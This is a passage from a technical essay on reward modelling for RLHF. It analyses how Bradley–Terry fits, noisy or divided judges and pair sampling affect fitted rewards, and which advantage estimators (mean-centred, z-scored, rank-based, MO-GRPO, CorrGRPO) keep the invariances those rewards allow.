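where $D$ is the distribution of alternatives in the dataset. The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a voting rule of this kind in the eighteenth century. With unlimited comparisons and a free reward for every response, the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda counts.

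*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* gives a short proof. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to the reward $r(y)$ to zero gives

$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))\big].$$

The fit therefore reproduces each response's average win rate, even when it mispredicts individual pairs. The right side increases with $r(y)$, so responses with higher average win rates get higher rewards. In the table above, A wins 60% of its comparisons with the other two responses, B wins 64% and C wins 26%. B gets the highest reward because it beats C so often.

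The theorem also guarantees the right order when all pairs share the same link, even if it is unknown. A better response then has a higher win rate against every alternative, and so a higher Borda count.

When people want different things, average win rates become a way of settling their disagreement. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that anonymous comparisons cannot identify the average of different groups' rewards. They give an example with two equally large groups, each of which follows its own Bradley–Terry model:

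| Response | First group's reward | Second group's reward | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Response 2 has the highest average. If response 3 makes up 2% of the sampled responses and the other two are equally common, response 2 also has a higher Borda count than response 1. Raising the share of response 3 to 4% gives response 1 the higher Borda count, even though no opinions change. If all three are sampled equally often, doubling the noise scale also reverses the order of responses 1 and 2. In a uniform population, doubling it would only halve the fitted gaps.

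Borda counts can also favour a response that no group strongly wants. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one group strongly prefers long summaries, a second strongly prefers short ones and a third slightly prefers medium ones. The medium summary has the highest Borda count but the lowest average reward. A developer may want the answer that fewest people object to, but should choose that objective deliberately instead of getting it by default from the loss function.

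### The choice of pairs

If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, changing how often judges see each pair affects only the precision of the fit. But Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that if the best Bradley–Terry fit for one sampling distribution does not reproduce the true preferences, another distribution over the same responses gives a fit with different reward gaps.

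The proof uses the fact that the fitted model matches each response's average win rate in the data. Suppose the model predicts the wrong win rate for $y$ against $y'$. Its errors for $y$ against the other responses must offset this one, because the average for $y$ is correct. If $y'$ then becomes more common in the data, the errors no longer cancel, and the rewards have to change.

In the example with A, B and C, if judges compared A with B twice as often as each of the other pairs, the fitted rewards would be 1.09 for A, 1.00 for B and 0 for C. The extra weight on that pair restores the correct order, even though the judges' preferences are the same as before.

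This matters in training because the policy changes while the reward model often does not. A reward fitted to the early policy's responses depends on that mixture, and its compromises may fit a later policy's responses poorly. Near-duplicates cause a similar problem, since 20 paraphrases of one answer give that answer 20 times as much weight in every other response's average. Munos and colleagues avoid the compromise by training a model that takes both responses as input and predicts the preference directly. Such a model can represent cycles, but it does not give each response a single reward.

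### How much evidence there is for such noise

Xing looked for inconsistent log-odds in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. The original data contained 57,477 votes on 64 models. Xing removed ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, then kept the largest connected set, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models.

If one reward explains the votes, the log-odds add up to zero around any cycle of models. Xing split the observed log-odds into the part that a set of scores can explain and a cyclic remainder, which made up 4.2% of the weighted sum of squares. To see how large a remainder chance alone would produce, Xing simulated votes from the fitted Bradley–Terry model 2,000 times. The remainder's share averaged 2.5% in these simulations and reached 4.2% in about 0.8% of them ($p = 0.008$).

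The votes therefore deviate slightly from the Bradley–Terry model. The best scores lose about 0.003 bits per comparison, part of which is sampling noise, and the result weakens to $p = 0.06$ when ties count as half a win for each side. The result also doesn't show that limited attention is the cause. The votes combine many people and prompts, and disagreement between people can also produce cycles. A link that isn't logistic would also leave a remainder, because log-odds would no longer equal quality differences. The scores belong to whole models, so the test is only indirect evidence about judgements of several responses to one prompt.

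A perceptual experiment that Xing reanalysed gives more direct evidence that people differ in sensitivity. Twenty-five people made 31,854 choices about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true difference was known on every trial. The slope relating this difference to the log-odds of a correct choice ranged from 0.45 for the least sensitive person to 2.70 for the most sensitive, a factor of six. These slopes imply that, at a difference of one step, the least sensitive person chooses correctly 61% of the time and the most sensitive 94%.

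Judging bars differs from judging essays, so the factor of six may not carry over to preference data. If it did, the effect on the fitted order would depend on how pairs were assigned to judges. Consider the case where people agree about quality and differ only in sensitivity. If the same mix of people judges every pair, the pooled rate is an average of increasing functions of the quality gap, so it also increases with the gap. All pairs then share one link of unknown shape, and the fitted order stays correct. If more sensitive people judge some pairs and less sensitive people judge others, the noise differs by pair and the order may be wrong. Assigning judges to pairs at random helps prevent this.

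### Scores that differ between prompts

None of these assumptions determines each prompt's constant, but the constants in a trained reward model may still be meaningful. In the *Poolwise* experiments described earlier, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that subtracting an estimate of each prompt's average score made the responses selected across prompts less helpful.

The subtraction replaced between 23% and 50% of the selected responses. On the scale from 0 to 4, the added responses averaged between 2.65 and 2.92 for each model, and the ones they replaced averaged between 3.15 and 3.31. Three of the six reward models had learned from ratings of individual responses, so their training data contained information about prompt averages. The other three had learned only from pairwise preferences, yet the average rating of their selections fell by 0.15 to 0.33 points, compared with 0.07 to 0.15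 for the models trained on ratings. This is probably because one network scores all prompts, so features that mark a good response to one prompt also raise scores on others.

An engineer who needs scores that are comparable across prompts can add data that fixes each prompt's constant. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained matched models with and without a target for each prompt's average rating. At the larger of two model sizes, the model without the target ordered more pairs correctly within prompts (76.1% against 75.3%), but the responses it selected across prompts were 0.12 points less helpful. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) adds labels of good, normal or bad to the comparisons for the same purpose.

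None of this is a reason to keep the constants in group-based advantages, because a policy has to answer whichever prompt it receives, whereas a dataset filter can keep five responses to one prompt and none to another.

### Checks on the preference data

Which assumption fits a dataset is partly an empirical question. Some of the checks below need only the existing labels, and others need a small additional study in which several people judge the same pairs.

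**Cycles.** Take prompts with at least three responses and collect enough judgements to estimate the rate for every pair. For responses A, B and C, compute

$$S = \ell_{AB}+\ell_{BC}+\ell_{CA},$$

which is zero if the Bradley–Terry model is correct. In the worked example with $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the sum is 2.0. With 100 judgements per pair, its standard error is about 0.42, so the inconsistency would be obvious. With 20 per pair, the standard error is about 0.94 and the result would be borderline. Many triples together can reveal a problem that no single one shows. The engineer can judge the total as Xing did, by simulating votes from the fitted model with the same number of judgements per pair.

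A failed test rules out a single reward with a logistic link, but not every reward. Passing doesn't prove that the reward is good, because the test can't detect a bonus that judges give equally to every bulleted answer. That bonus cancels around each cycle but remains in the fitted reward.

**Calibration by prompt type.** One way to check calibration is to group held-out pairs by prompt type and predicted reward gap, then compare each group's preference rate with the predicted rate. Pairs with a predicted gap of 1 should have a rate of about 73%. If coding pairs match this but creative-writing pairs have a rate of 60%, the model overstates the creative-writing gaps by a factor of about 2.5 at that point. A logistic regression of the choices on the predicted gap, fitted separately for each type, summarises calibration as one slope per type. If the slopes differ, the reward's scale relative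 to the judges' choices differs between types. If the preference rates instead depart from the logistic curve in the same way for every type, this suggests that the types share a link function other than the logistic.

Good calibration shows only that the reward gaps match the log-odds. In the earlier example of cookery and tax questions, the fitted rewards would be perfectly calibrated, because they already include the different noise scales. To find out whether the tax answers are really closer in quality, the engineer needs evidence beyond ordinary labels, such as judgements from tax experts with plenty of time.

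One label per pair is not enough to tell whether individual judges are unsure or the population is divided. Asking several people about the same pair gives its preference rate, and asking each person twice shows whether the variation is within people or between them. Suppose that 60% of judgements favour the first response. If every judge chooses it with a probability of 60%, two answers from the same person agree only 52% of the time. If 60% of judges always choose it and the others never do, the two answers always agree. Judges should see the pair again after a delay and with the responses in the opposite order, so that they do not repeat a remembered answer or a preference for the response on the left.

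Response times add information that repeated labels lack. In the experiment with rotated bars, people took 2.2 seconds on average when the two options were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response time is only loosely related to the size of the difference, and a slow answer may also mean that a text is long, so an engineer would have to compare response times between pairs of similar length.

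An engineer can also retrain the reward model on the same responses and judges, but change how often each kind of pair appears. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct and the data are plentiful, the reward gaps between responses should barely move. If the model is misspecified, the gaps depend on the sampling, by Munos and colleagues' theorem. A neural reward model's scores also vary from run to run, so the comparison requires several training runs with different random seeds. If the order of responses within prompts changes by more than this variation, even the ranks are unreliable, and changing the advantage estimator cannot fix them.

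## Choosing an advantage estimator to match the reward

An advantage estimator matches a reward model if its advantages are unaffected by the arbitrary features of the reward and preserve everything that the comparisons determined. Skalse and colleagues catalogued invariances partly to help engineers choose data for a given use. In RLHF the data often already exist, so the remaining choice is how to turn the fitted reward into advantages. The table lists the estimator that fits each assumption about the judges.

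| Assumption about the judges | Arbitrary in the fitted reward | Matching advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic link, one noise scale | One constant per prompt | Leave-one-out or mean-centred |
| Logistic link, noise scale differs by prompt | One constant and one positive factor per prompt | z-score, in groups of three or more |
| Unknown link, very many alternatives | The spacing too, if the fit assumed the wrong link | z-score, after refitting with the estimated link |
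| Unknown link, few alternatives | Much of the spacing | No exact match; rank is the safe choice |
| No errors | Everything except the order | Rank |
| Noise differs by pair, or judges disagree | Possibly the order as well | None |

In the first row, the common noise scale is also unknown, but the learning rate or a batch-wide divisor can compensate for it. In the fourth row, ranks discard a little real information about which gaps are larger.

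If an estimator doesn't ignore the arbitrary features of a reward, those features can affect training. In the earlier example with the batch-mean baseline, a constant in one prompt's scores made the best response to another prompt less likely. But an estimator that ignores too much discards information from people's judgements. Rank-based advantages, for example, are the same whether 51% or 95% of judges prefer a response to the next best one.

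### Noisy judges or lower stakes

As in the example of cookery and tax questions, suppose two prompts each have four responses with true qualities of 0, 1, 2 and 5, but the second prompt's judges are noisier, this time by a factor of four. The Bradley–Terry fit gives rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 5 for the first prompt and 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.25 for the second.

The best response has a leave-one-out advantage of 4 on the first prompt and 1 on the second, but a z-score of 1.60 on both. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on training recommendation models, measures a group's weight by the sum of its squared advantages. By this measure, mean-centring gives the first prompt 16 times the weight of the second. Z-scoring gives the same weight to every group whose rewards are not all equal.

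A network shares its parameters between prompts, so a change that improves one answer can make another worse. The smaller advantages on the second prompt can therefore do more than slow down learning there, which is all they would do if each prompt had its own parameters. Suppose the policy produces the four responses to each prompt equally often, and an update would move 6 percentage points of probability from the worst response to the best on the first prompt, and 12 points from the best to the worst on the second. With large groups, mean-centred training follows the expected fitted reward, and z-scored training follows the same quantity divided by each prompt's standard deviation.

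| Effect of the update | First prompt | Second prompt | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| On true quality, if the second prompt's judges are noisier | +0.30 | −0.60 | −0.30 |
| On the mean-centred objective | +0.30 | −0.15 | +0.15 |
| On the z-scored objective | +0.16 | −0.32 | −0.16 |

Mean-centring favours this harmful update because it underweights the second prompt. Z-scoring corrects the weights and opposes the update.

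Suppose instead that the judges are equally careful on both prompts, and that the true qualities of the second prompt's responses are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.25. The first prompt might ask about the dose of a medicine and the second about the wording of a birthday card. The preference rates, fitted rewards and both sets of advantages are the same as before. But the update now changes true quality by +0.30 on the first prompt and −0.15 on the second, so it is worth making. Mean-centring pushes training towards this update, while z-scoring removes the difference in stakes and pushes training away from it.

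The two cases, and mixtures of them, fit the comparisons equally well. If the second prompt's judges were twice as noisy and its quality gaps half as large, the update would leave total quality unchanged, and neither estimator would weight the prompts correctly.

An engineer who measured the noise scales separately could multiply each prompt's fitted rewards by its noise scale and use leave-one-out advantages. This would give both prompts rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 5 in the first case and leave the rewards unchanged in the second.

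Z-scoring also requires enough labels to measure the small gaps on noisy prompts. *Many Right Answers* points out that if the gaps in a group are no larger than the estimation error, the signs of its z-scores depend on which people happened to respond.

### Stakes that choices do not show

Mean-centring preserves differences in stakes only if they appear in the preference rates. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example where they don't. Nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with one, and accurate health information to dangerous medical advice. The Bradley–Terry model therefore gives both improvements about the same reward gap, and no estimator in the table can recover the difference in importance.

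Whitfill and Slocum prove that if the labels record only which response won, no algorithm can always select the most preferred model from every set of feasible models. This result matters in practice because training trades prompts off against one another. When they tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run, the average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

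Their remedy is to ask people how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. Five people gave amounts for more than 25,000 pairs, which took them roughly 6–10% longer than ordinary comparisons. A model trained to match the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained by DPO on the choices alone. A model can therefore learn to predict the amounts, but nobody had to pay them, and the test favours a model trained on the same kind of label.

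A reward trained on these amounts is meant to have gaps that are comparable across prompts, so leave-one-out advantages suit it. Z-scoring would remove that comparability, which the extra labelling was meant to provide.

### Why a scale-invariant estimator is biased

The leave-one-out estimate equals the gradient of expected reward on average, for any reward function. No estimator that ignores scale can have this property. Let $g(r)$ be the expected update that an estimator produces from reward $r$, and let $\nabla J(r)$ be the true gradient of expected reward. If the estimator were unbiased for every reward, it would be unbiased for both $r$ and $2r$, so

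$$g(r) = \nabla J(r) \quad\text{and}\quad g(2r) = \nabla J(2r) = 2\,\nabla J(r).$$

But a scale-invariant estimator computes the same advantages from $r$ and $2r$, so $g(2r) = g(r)$. Then $\nabla J(r) = 2\,\nabla J(r)$, which is possible only if the gradient is zero. The argument applies to z-scores, ranks and win rates, for any group size. A fixed correction factor would not help, because it would multiply $g(r)$ and $g(2r)$ equally and leave them equal.

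For a single prompt, an estimator that ignores reward scale might get the gradient's direction right and only its length wrong, as z-scoring does with very large groups. With several prompts, the direction can be wrong too. Doubling the rewards for one prompt doubles that prompt's contribution to the true gradient, which usually turns the total towards that contribution, but the estimator produces the same total as before.

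*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that with right-or-wrong rewards and very large groups, z-scored training raises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$, where $p$ is the probability that the policy answers a prompt correctly. The slope of this function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 4.6 at 5% or 95%. Raising one prompt's success rate from 5% to 6% therefore increases the z-scored objective more than raising another's from 50% to 52%, although the second change adds twice as many correct answers.

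If the reward for a response is random, group normalization can push the policy in the wrong direction even on a single prompt. Suppose a policy forecasts an event that happens 75% of the time, and its reward is minus the squared error of its forecast. A group contains forecasts of 0.7 and 0.9. The first has the higher expected reward, −0.19 against −0.21. But 0.9 is closer to the outcome whenever the event happens, so its z-score is 1 in 75% of cases and −1 in the rest, an average of 0.5. Training therefore pushes towards the overconfident forecast. With leave-one-out advantages, 0.9 would get −0.02 on average. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) shows that the general cause is dividing by the standard deviation, which scales the rewards by a different factor when the event happens than when it doesn't.

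The bias can also change where training ends up. Gao and colleagues calculated where the probability of one of two surviving answers would settle in training with a diversity bonus. For groups of four, it was 0.875 without division by the standard deviation and 0.686 with it. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with division reached 0.695.

These results count against z-scoring when the reward's scale is meaningful. If the scale is arbitrary, an unbiased gradient is less useful. In the example with noisier judges, the leave-one-out gradient is unbiased for the fitted reward, but the fitted reward gives the second prompt a quarter of the weight it should have.

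Other training steps can also add bias. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) analyses training that keeps only groups containing both right and wrong answers. This selection biases the estimated advantage of a right answer, and dividing by the standard deviation rescales the bias without removing it.

### Order alone does not rank policies

Knowing the order of all the responses is enough to say which one is best. It is often not enough to say which of two policies is better, because a policy produces a mixture of responses. Take one policy that always earns a reward of 2, and another that earns 0 or 5 with equal probability. The transform $\log(1+r)$ preserves the order of the rewards but reverses the order of the policies:

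| Policy | Average reward | Average log(1 + r) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Always 2 | 2.00 | 1.10 |
| 0 or 5, with equal probability | 2.50 | 0.90 |

After the transform, which policy is better depends on whether the middle reward is above or below the midpoint of the other two. Equally spaced rank advantages don't depend on this, and they favour neither policy because each outscores the other half the time.

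The rewards 0, 2 and 5 belong to responses a, c and d in the running example. Even without knowing the link function, the engineer can use noisy comparisons within that group to tell whether c or an even mixture of a and d has the higher average quality. Judges prefer d to c more often than they prefer c to a, so c's quality is less than halfway from a's to d's, and the even mixture is better on average. But if the mixture produced d only 45% of the time, the engineer could not tell which was better from comparisons between the group's four responses alone.

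Every increasing transform agrees about two policies when one of them has first-order stochastic dominance over the other. This means that, for every threshold $t$, the first policy is at least as likely as the second to earn a reward of $t$ or more, and is strictly more likely for some $t$. To see why this is enough, list the possible rewards in order as $v_0 < v_1 < \dots < v_m$. For any transform $f$,

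$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[f(r)] = f(v_0) + \sum_{k=1}^{m}\big(f(v_k)-f(v_{k-1})\big)\,\Pr\nolimits_\pi(r \ge v_k).$$

If $f$ is strictly increasing, every difference in the sum is positive, so the policy with the higher probabilities has the higher average.

Conversely, if neither policy dominates and their reward distributions differ, each policy is more likely than the other to reach some reward threshold. A transform with a large enough jump at one of these thresholds gives a higher expected reward to the policy that reaches it more often, so different transforms can rank the two policies differently.

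In the table, the first policy reaches a reward of 2 more often and the second reaches 5 more often, so neither dominates. A policy that earns 2 or 5 with equal probability would dominate the one that always earns 2. If each prompt may have its own transform, the better policy must reach every reward threshold at least as often as the other on every prompt.

### Selecting a response and training a policy

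In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue that learning the reward up to an increasing transform is enough, because such a transform does not affect the results of optimisation. This holds for best-of-n sampling, which generates $n$ responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score, because an increasing transform never changes which response scores highest.

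The claim also holds for a policy that can produce the best response to every prompt with certainty. It can fail when something prevents this, such as a KL penalty or parameters shared between prompts. Training then selects between mixtures of responses, and an increasing transform can reverse the selection, as it can between the policy that always earns 2 and the one that earns 0 or 5.

Sun and colleagues tested reward models in more than 12,000 set-ups, always by best-of-n sampling with 500 responses per prompt. They chose this method partly because training a separate policy for each set-up with PPO would have taken too much compute. The experiments are therefore good evidence about selecting responses, but they do not test the claim for policy gradients.

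Their condition is also stronger than a correct order within each prompt, because the learned reward must also correctly order pairs of responses to different prompts. The same increasing transform must therefore apply to all prompts. They recommend asking judges to compare responses across prompts, which improved the selected responses in their simulations. Such comparisons can help train a better reward model, but group-based advantages still discard the per-prompt constants that the comparisons determine.

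The main alternative to Bradley–Terry in their experiments is a classifier that takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. Its score is the log-odds of winning against a typical opponent, so the gaps between scores depend on which opponents were in the data. If each response in the running group faces the other three equally often, the classifier's scores for a, b, c and d are −1.89, −0.67, 0.21 and 3.70. The order is right, but the gaps are 1.22, 0.88 and 3.49 instead of 1, 1 and 3, and z-scores would give c a slightly negative advantage instead of zero. This change of training method can change every advantage in the table except the rank advantages.

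### Better than the reference, but not the best

Under a KL penalty, a reward that puts responses in the same order as the true reward guarantees some improvement. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that the best policy for any such "rank-preserving" reward earns a higher expected true reward than the reference policy, provided that the reference policy can produce every response and the responses are not all equally good.

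The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}/Z$, a factor that grows with the reward. The average factor under the reference policy is 1, so the responses above any reward threshold have an average factor of at least 1. The best policy therefore reaches every threshold at least as often as the reference policy does. This property, called stochastic dominance, implies that the best policy improves the average of every increasing transform of the true reward.

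The improvement may be small, though. Suppose the reference policy produces the four responses in the running group equally often, and the penalty weight is 1. A second reward model scores the responses 0, 4.8, 4.9 and 5, which keeps the order and range the same.

| Policy | Expected true reward |
|---|---:|
| Reference policy | 2.00 |
| Best policy for rewards 0, 4.8, 4.9 and 5 | 2.79 |
| Best policy for rewards 0, 1, 2 and 5 | 4.76 |

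The second model separates the worst response from the rest but barely distinguishes the other three. Lowering the penalty weight would eventually make d dominant under either reward, but only by letting the policy move further from the reference.

The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact optimum for a single prompt in isolation. The guarantee can fail when prompts share parameters. In the example with noisier judges, the fitted reward orders every response correctly on both prompts, yet mean-centred training favours an update that lowers total true quality by 0.30.

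Nishimori and colleagues use the theorem to justify losses that tolerate mislabelled comparisons but do not recover the size of reward gaps. An example is the sigmoid loss, $\ell(z)=\sigma(-z)$, where $z$ is the reward gap in favour of the labelled winner. Averaged over judges, this loss keeps falling as the gap grows, whether 60% or 95% of them prefer the first response. The size of the gap is therefore arbitrary, as it is when judges never choose the worse response, so rank-based advantages are the natural match for these rewards.

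In return, the order becomes more reliable. Nishimori and colleagues trained reward models on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit had the higher true reward, and flipped 40% of the labels. The sigmoid loss ordered 68.8% of test pairs correctly, and the logistic loss 58.3%. The researchers acknowledge that making flips equally likely for close and distant pairs is unrealistic, because people make more mistakes when two responses are similar.

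### How much ordinal data can cost

In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) study how far from the best policy an algorithm can end up if it sees only comparisons. They model a pretrained network as a fixed set of $m$ strategies for answering queries. Training can change which strategy the network uses for which queries, but cannot add strategies. There are far more queries than strategies or internal representations, so the network can't learn a separate choice for each query.

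For every query, a judge compares the results of any two strategies without error, and the algorithm can request unlimited comparisons. They prove that even with this ideal data, for any pretrained network and any algorithm, there are utilities for which the trained policy is worse than the best achievable one by a factor of order $\sqrt{m}$. This remains true if the utilities for each query are between 0 and 1 and sum to 1 over the strategies.

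A simplified version of the proof has 100 strategies and ten equally large groups of queries that the network cannot tell apart. Each group has a different favourite strategy. The algorithm has to give each strategy a probability, so at least one of the ten favourites gets 10% or less. Suppose that this favourite has a utility of 1 in its own group, where every other strategy has almost none, and that every strategy has a utility of about 0.01 in the other nine groups. Tiny differences in utility preserve each group's original order, so the comparisons are the same as if all ten groups had equal stakes.

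Always using the neglected favourite would earn $0.1\times 1 + 0.9\times 0.01 = 0.109$ on average. The algorithm's policy earns at most $0.1\times 0.1 + 0.9\times 0.01 = 0.019$, so the ratio between the two is at least 5.7. With $\sqrt{m}$ groups instead of ten, this ratio grows in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$.

The result describes a worst case in which the utilities are chosen to exploit whatever the algorithm does, so it doesn't predict the loss in an ordinary training run. It also depends on the policy being unable to tell queries apart. If the policy could recognise every query and use the best strategy for it, the order would be enough. Best-of-n sampling comes closer to this because it chooses separately for each query, so the theorem doesn't contradict Sun and colleagues' claim about selecting responses.

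Noise does not necessarily help. Zhao and colleagues also consider judges who prefer strategy $i$ to strategy $j$ with probability $u_i/(u_i+u_j)$, where $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the utilities. This is a Bradley–Terry model in which the fitted reward is the logarithm of utility. Multiplying all the utilities for one query by ten only adds a constant to that query's fitted reward, so every preference rate stays the same. The comparisons therefore cannot show which queries matter more, and the worst-case factor grows in proportion to $m$ itself. Mean-centring correctly removes the constant, but the constant reflects how much is at stake in the query.

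Zhao and colleagues think these limits matter most for strategies that are rarely the best choice for a single query but do well overall, such as checking one's work. They took 50 reasoning questions, each with one correct answer that backtracked and one that did not. A language model judge chose the direct answer in a substantial majority of pairs. The test could not show the benefit of backtracking, because it included no cases where the direct answer was wrong.

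A little data on how strong preferences are can remove most of the worst-case loss. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that keeps the loss within a constant factor with a number of utility questions that grows only as $\log^2 m$. People could answer these by flagging especially bad responses or saying how strongly they prefer one response to another.

### Training with an unknown link

Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, prove a more positive result for judges whose link function is unknown. Their algorithm doesn't fit a reward model. At each step it does the following:

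1. It adds a small random vector to the policy's parameters to create a second policy.
2. It samples $N$ pairs of batches, with $D$ trajectories from each policy in every pair.
3. It asks a judge which batch in each pair is better.
4. It moves the parameters along the random vector if the second policy wins the majority of the votes, and in the opposite direction if it loses.

The majority vote estimates only which policy has the higher expected return. If the estimate is right, the step has a positive correlation with the true gradient. The link must be smooth, strictly increasing and symmetric between the two options, but the algorithm doesn't need its formula. Zhang and Ying prove that the policy approaches a stationary point, up to an error that shrinks as $N$ and $D$ grow. At a stationary point, small changes to the parameters no longer improve the expected return, though the policy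 may not be the best one.

This result is compatible with the limits on ordinal data because the judge answers a harder question than in ordinary preference labeling, where it only compares one response with another. Here the preference depends on the difference between the average returns of two batches, so the judge has to weigh a large gain on one trajectory against several small losses on others. If the batches mix prompts, the judge also has to weigh the stakes of one prompt against those of another.

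An example based on one in Zhang and Ying's appendix shows why single comparisons are not enough. One policy always earns 1. The other earns 2 with a probability of 10%, 5 with a probability of 18%, and nothing otherwise. The second policy has the higher average, 1.1, but wins only 28% of single comparisons if the judge always picks the higher return. Batch averages are more reliable, but it takes about 370 trajectories for the standard error of the second policy's average to fall to 0.1, the size of its lead. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not be able to average large batches accurately.

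In Zhang and Ying's main robotics experiments, each vote compared only one pair of trajectories. They explain that this was enough because the simulated environments are mostly deterministic, so one trajectory measures a policy's expected return fairly precisely. On a simulated running robot, replacing a logistic link with a linear one reduced the final return of Sign-SZPO from 1,589 to 1,542, and that of a similar algorithm that assumed a logistic link from 1,734 to 1,346.

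## Checking that the rest of the update keeps the invariance

An invariance class describes a formula that turns raw rewards into advantages. A training program often adjusts the rewards before applying that formula, and afterwards combines the advantages with penalties, clipping rules and an optimiser. Each of these steps can make the update depend on a feature of the reward that the formula would otherwise remove.

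### Changes to the reward before the advantage

OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide*, the manual of an open-source training library, lists a default clip that limits raw rewards to between −10 and 10 before advantages are computed. The running group's rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 5 pass through unchanged. But if the arbitrary constant for this prompt were 8 higher, the rewards would be 8, 9, 10 and 13, and the clip would lower the last one to 10. The leave-one-out advantages would then be −1.67, −0.33, 1 and 1 instead of −2.67, −1.33, 0 and 4. If the constant were 40 higher, the clip would lower all four rewards to 10, and every advantage would be zero under any of the estimators.

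Clipping the centred rewards instead of the raw rewards keeps the invariance to per-prompt shifts, and clipping the z-scores also keeps the invariance to scale.

OpenRLHF can also penalize responses that hit the length limit. With a coefficient between 0 and 1, it multiplies their rewards by the coefficient, which lowers a reward only if it is positive. Suppose response d hits the limit and the coefficient is 0.3. Its reward falls from 5 to 1.5, below response c's. If all four rewards had been 10 lower, d's reward would have risen from −5 to −1.5, widening its lead. Even rank-based advantages then depend on the arbitrary constant added to every reward. Subtracting a fixed amount as the penalty would keep the invariance to shifts, but not to scale.

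Filters can also break the invariance. The library can drop samples whose scores fall outside a chosen range, which makes sense for right-or-wrong scores between 0 and 1. But with a learned reward, a per-prompt shift would change which responses reach the estimator.

### Several rewards

Many programs add up several rewards, for example one for helpfulness and one for brevity. With mean-centred advantages, centring before or after the addition gives the same result. A shift in either reward cancels, but rescaling one reward changes its weight. With z-scores, normalizing each reward before the addition generally gives a different result from normalizing the sum.

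GRPO normally adds the rewards and then z-scores the total. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, instead z-score each reward within the group and then add the results:

$$A_i^{\text{MO}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{R_{k,i}-\bar R_k}{s_k},$$

where $R_{k,i}$ is the $k$-th reward of response $i$, and $\bar R_k$ and $s_k$ are that reward's mean and standard deviation in the group. The table adds a brevity reward to the running group and shows the advantages before and after multiplying that reward by ten.

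| Response | Helpfulness | Brevity | Add, then z-score | Same, with brevity × 10 | z-score, then add (either scale) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| a | 0 | 3 | −0.82 | 0.93 | −0.07 |
| b | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1.05 | 0.47 |
| c | 2 | 1 | −0.82 | −1.17 | −1.00 |
| d | 5 | 1 | 1.63 | −0.82 | 0.60 |

If the program adds the rewards before z-scoring them, changing the units of the brevity reward causes training to make the best response less likely. Z-scoring each reward before adding them prevents this.

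Ichihara and colleagues prove that replacing each reward $R_k$ by $a_kR_k+b_k$, with its own positive $a_k$, leaves the order of MO-GRPO's advantages unchanged. The advantages themselves also stay the same, because each is a sum of z-scores that the replacement doesn't change. In a second proposition, they state that GRPO and Dr. GRPO lack this property. Multiplying the total reward by a positive constant leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, but multiplying its components by different constants can change them.

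They also calculate each reward's correlation with the advantage in very large groups. For two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98 under GRPO, and both are 0.71 under MO-GRPO.

An engineer may want some rewards to have more influence than others. Multiplying a reward by a weight has no effect if the program then z-scores it, so the weights have to multiply the z-scores. A reward that barely varies within a group also counts as much as one that varies a lot, so the problem of tiny differences recurs for each reward separately.

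The *GRPO Trainer* page in the documentation for Hugging Face's TRL library describes both orders. The default adds the rewards and then normalises the sum. The alternative z-scores each reward, adds the results with the engineer's weights, and then normalises again over the batch.

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, keep the raw total and change only the divisor. The variance of a total is the sum of all the variances and covariances of its parts, so rewards with large scales dominate GRPO's divisor. In their example with three rewards, the variance of the third makes up 91% of that sum. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances with correlations:

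$$A_i = \frac{\sum_{l}(R_{l,i}-\bar R_l)}{\sqrt{\sum_{l,m}\rho_{lm}}+\epsilon},$$

where $\rho_{lm}$ is the correlation between rewards $l$ and $m$ within the group, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The third reward's own term then makes up only 19% of the sum.

This keeps the relative weights that the engineer chose and the invariance to shifts in each reward. The divisor no longer depends on the rewards' scales, so the formula loses GRPO's invariance to multiplying all the rewards by the same factor. Tripling all the rewards triples the numerator and leaves the divisor unchanged, so the advantages triple. With only one reward, the divisor is 1 and the formula gives ordinary mean-centred advantages.

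CorrGRPO uses one divisor for the whole group, so it changes how much a prompt counts but not which of its responses the update favours. In the example above, multiplying the brevity reward by ten still reverses the update for response d, whose advantage goes from 3.2 to −11.1.

The divisor can also be zero when the total reward differs between responses, leaving only $\epsilon$ to keep the advantages finite. This happens when two rewards move in exactly opposite directions, so their correlations sum to zero, but one varies more than the other. In groups of two, the divisor is zero whenever the two rewards rank the responses in opposite orders. GRPO avoids this problem because its standard deviation is zero only if every response has the same total.

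### The constant added to the standard deviation

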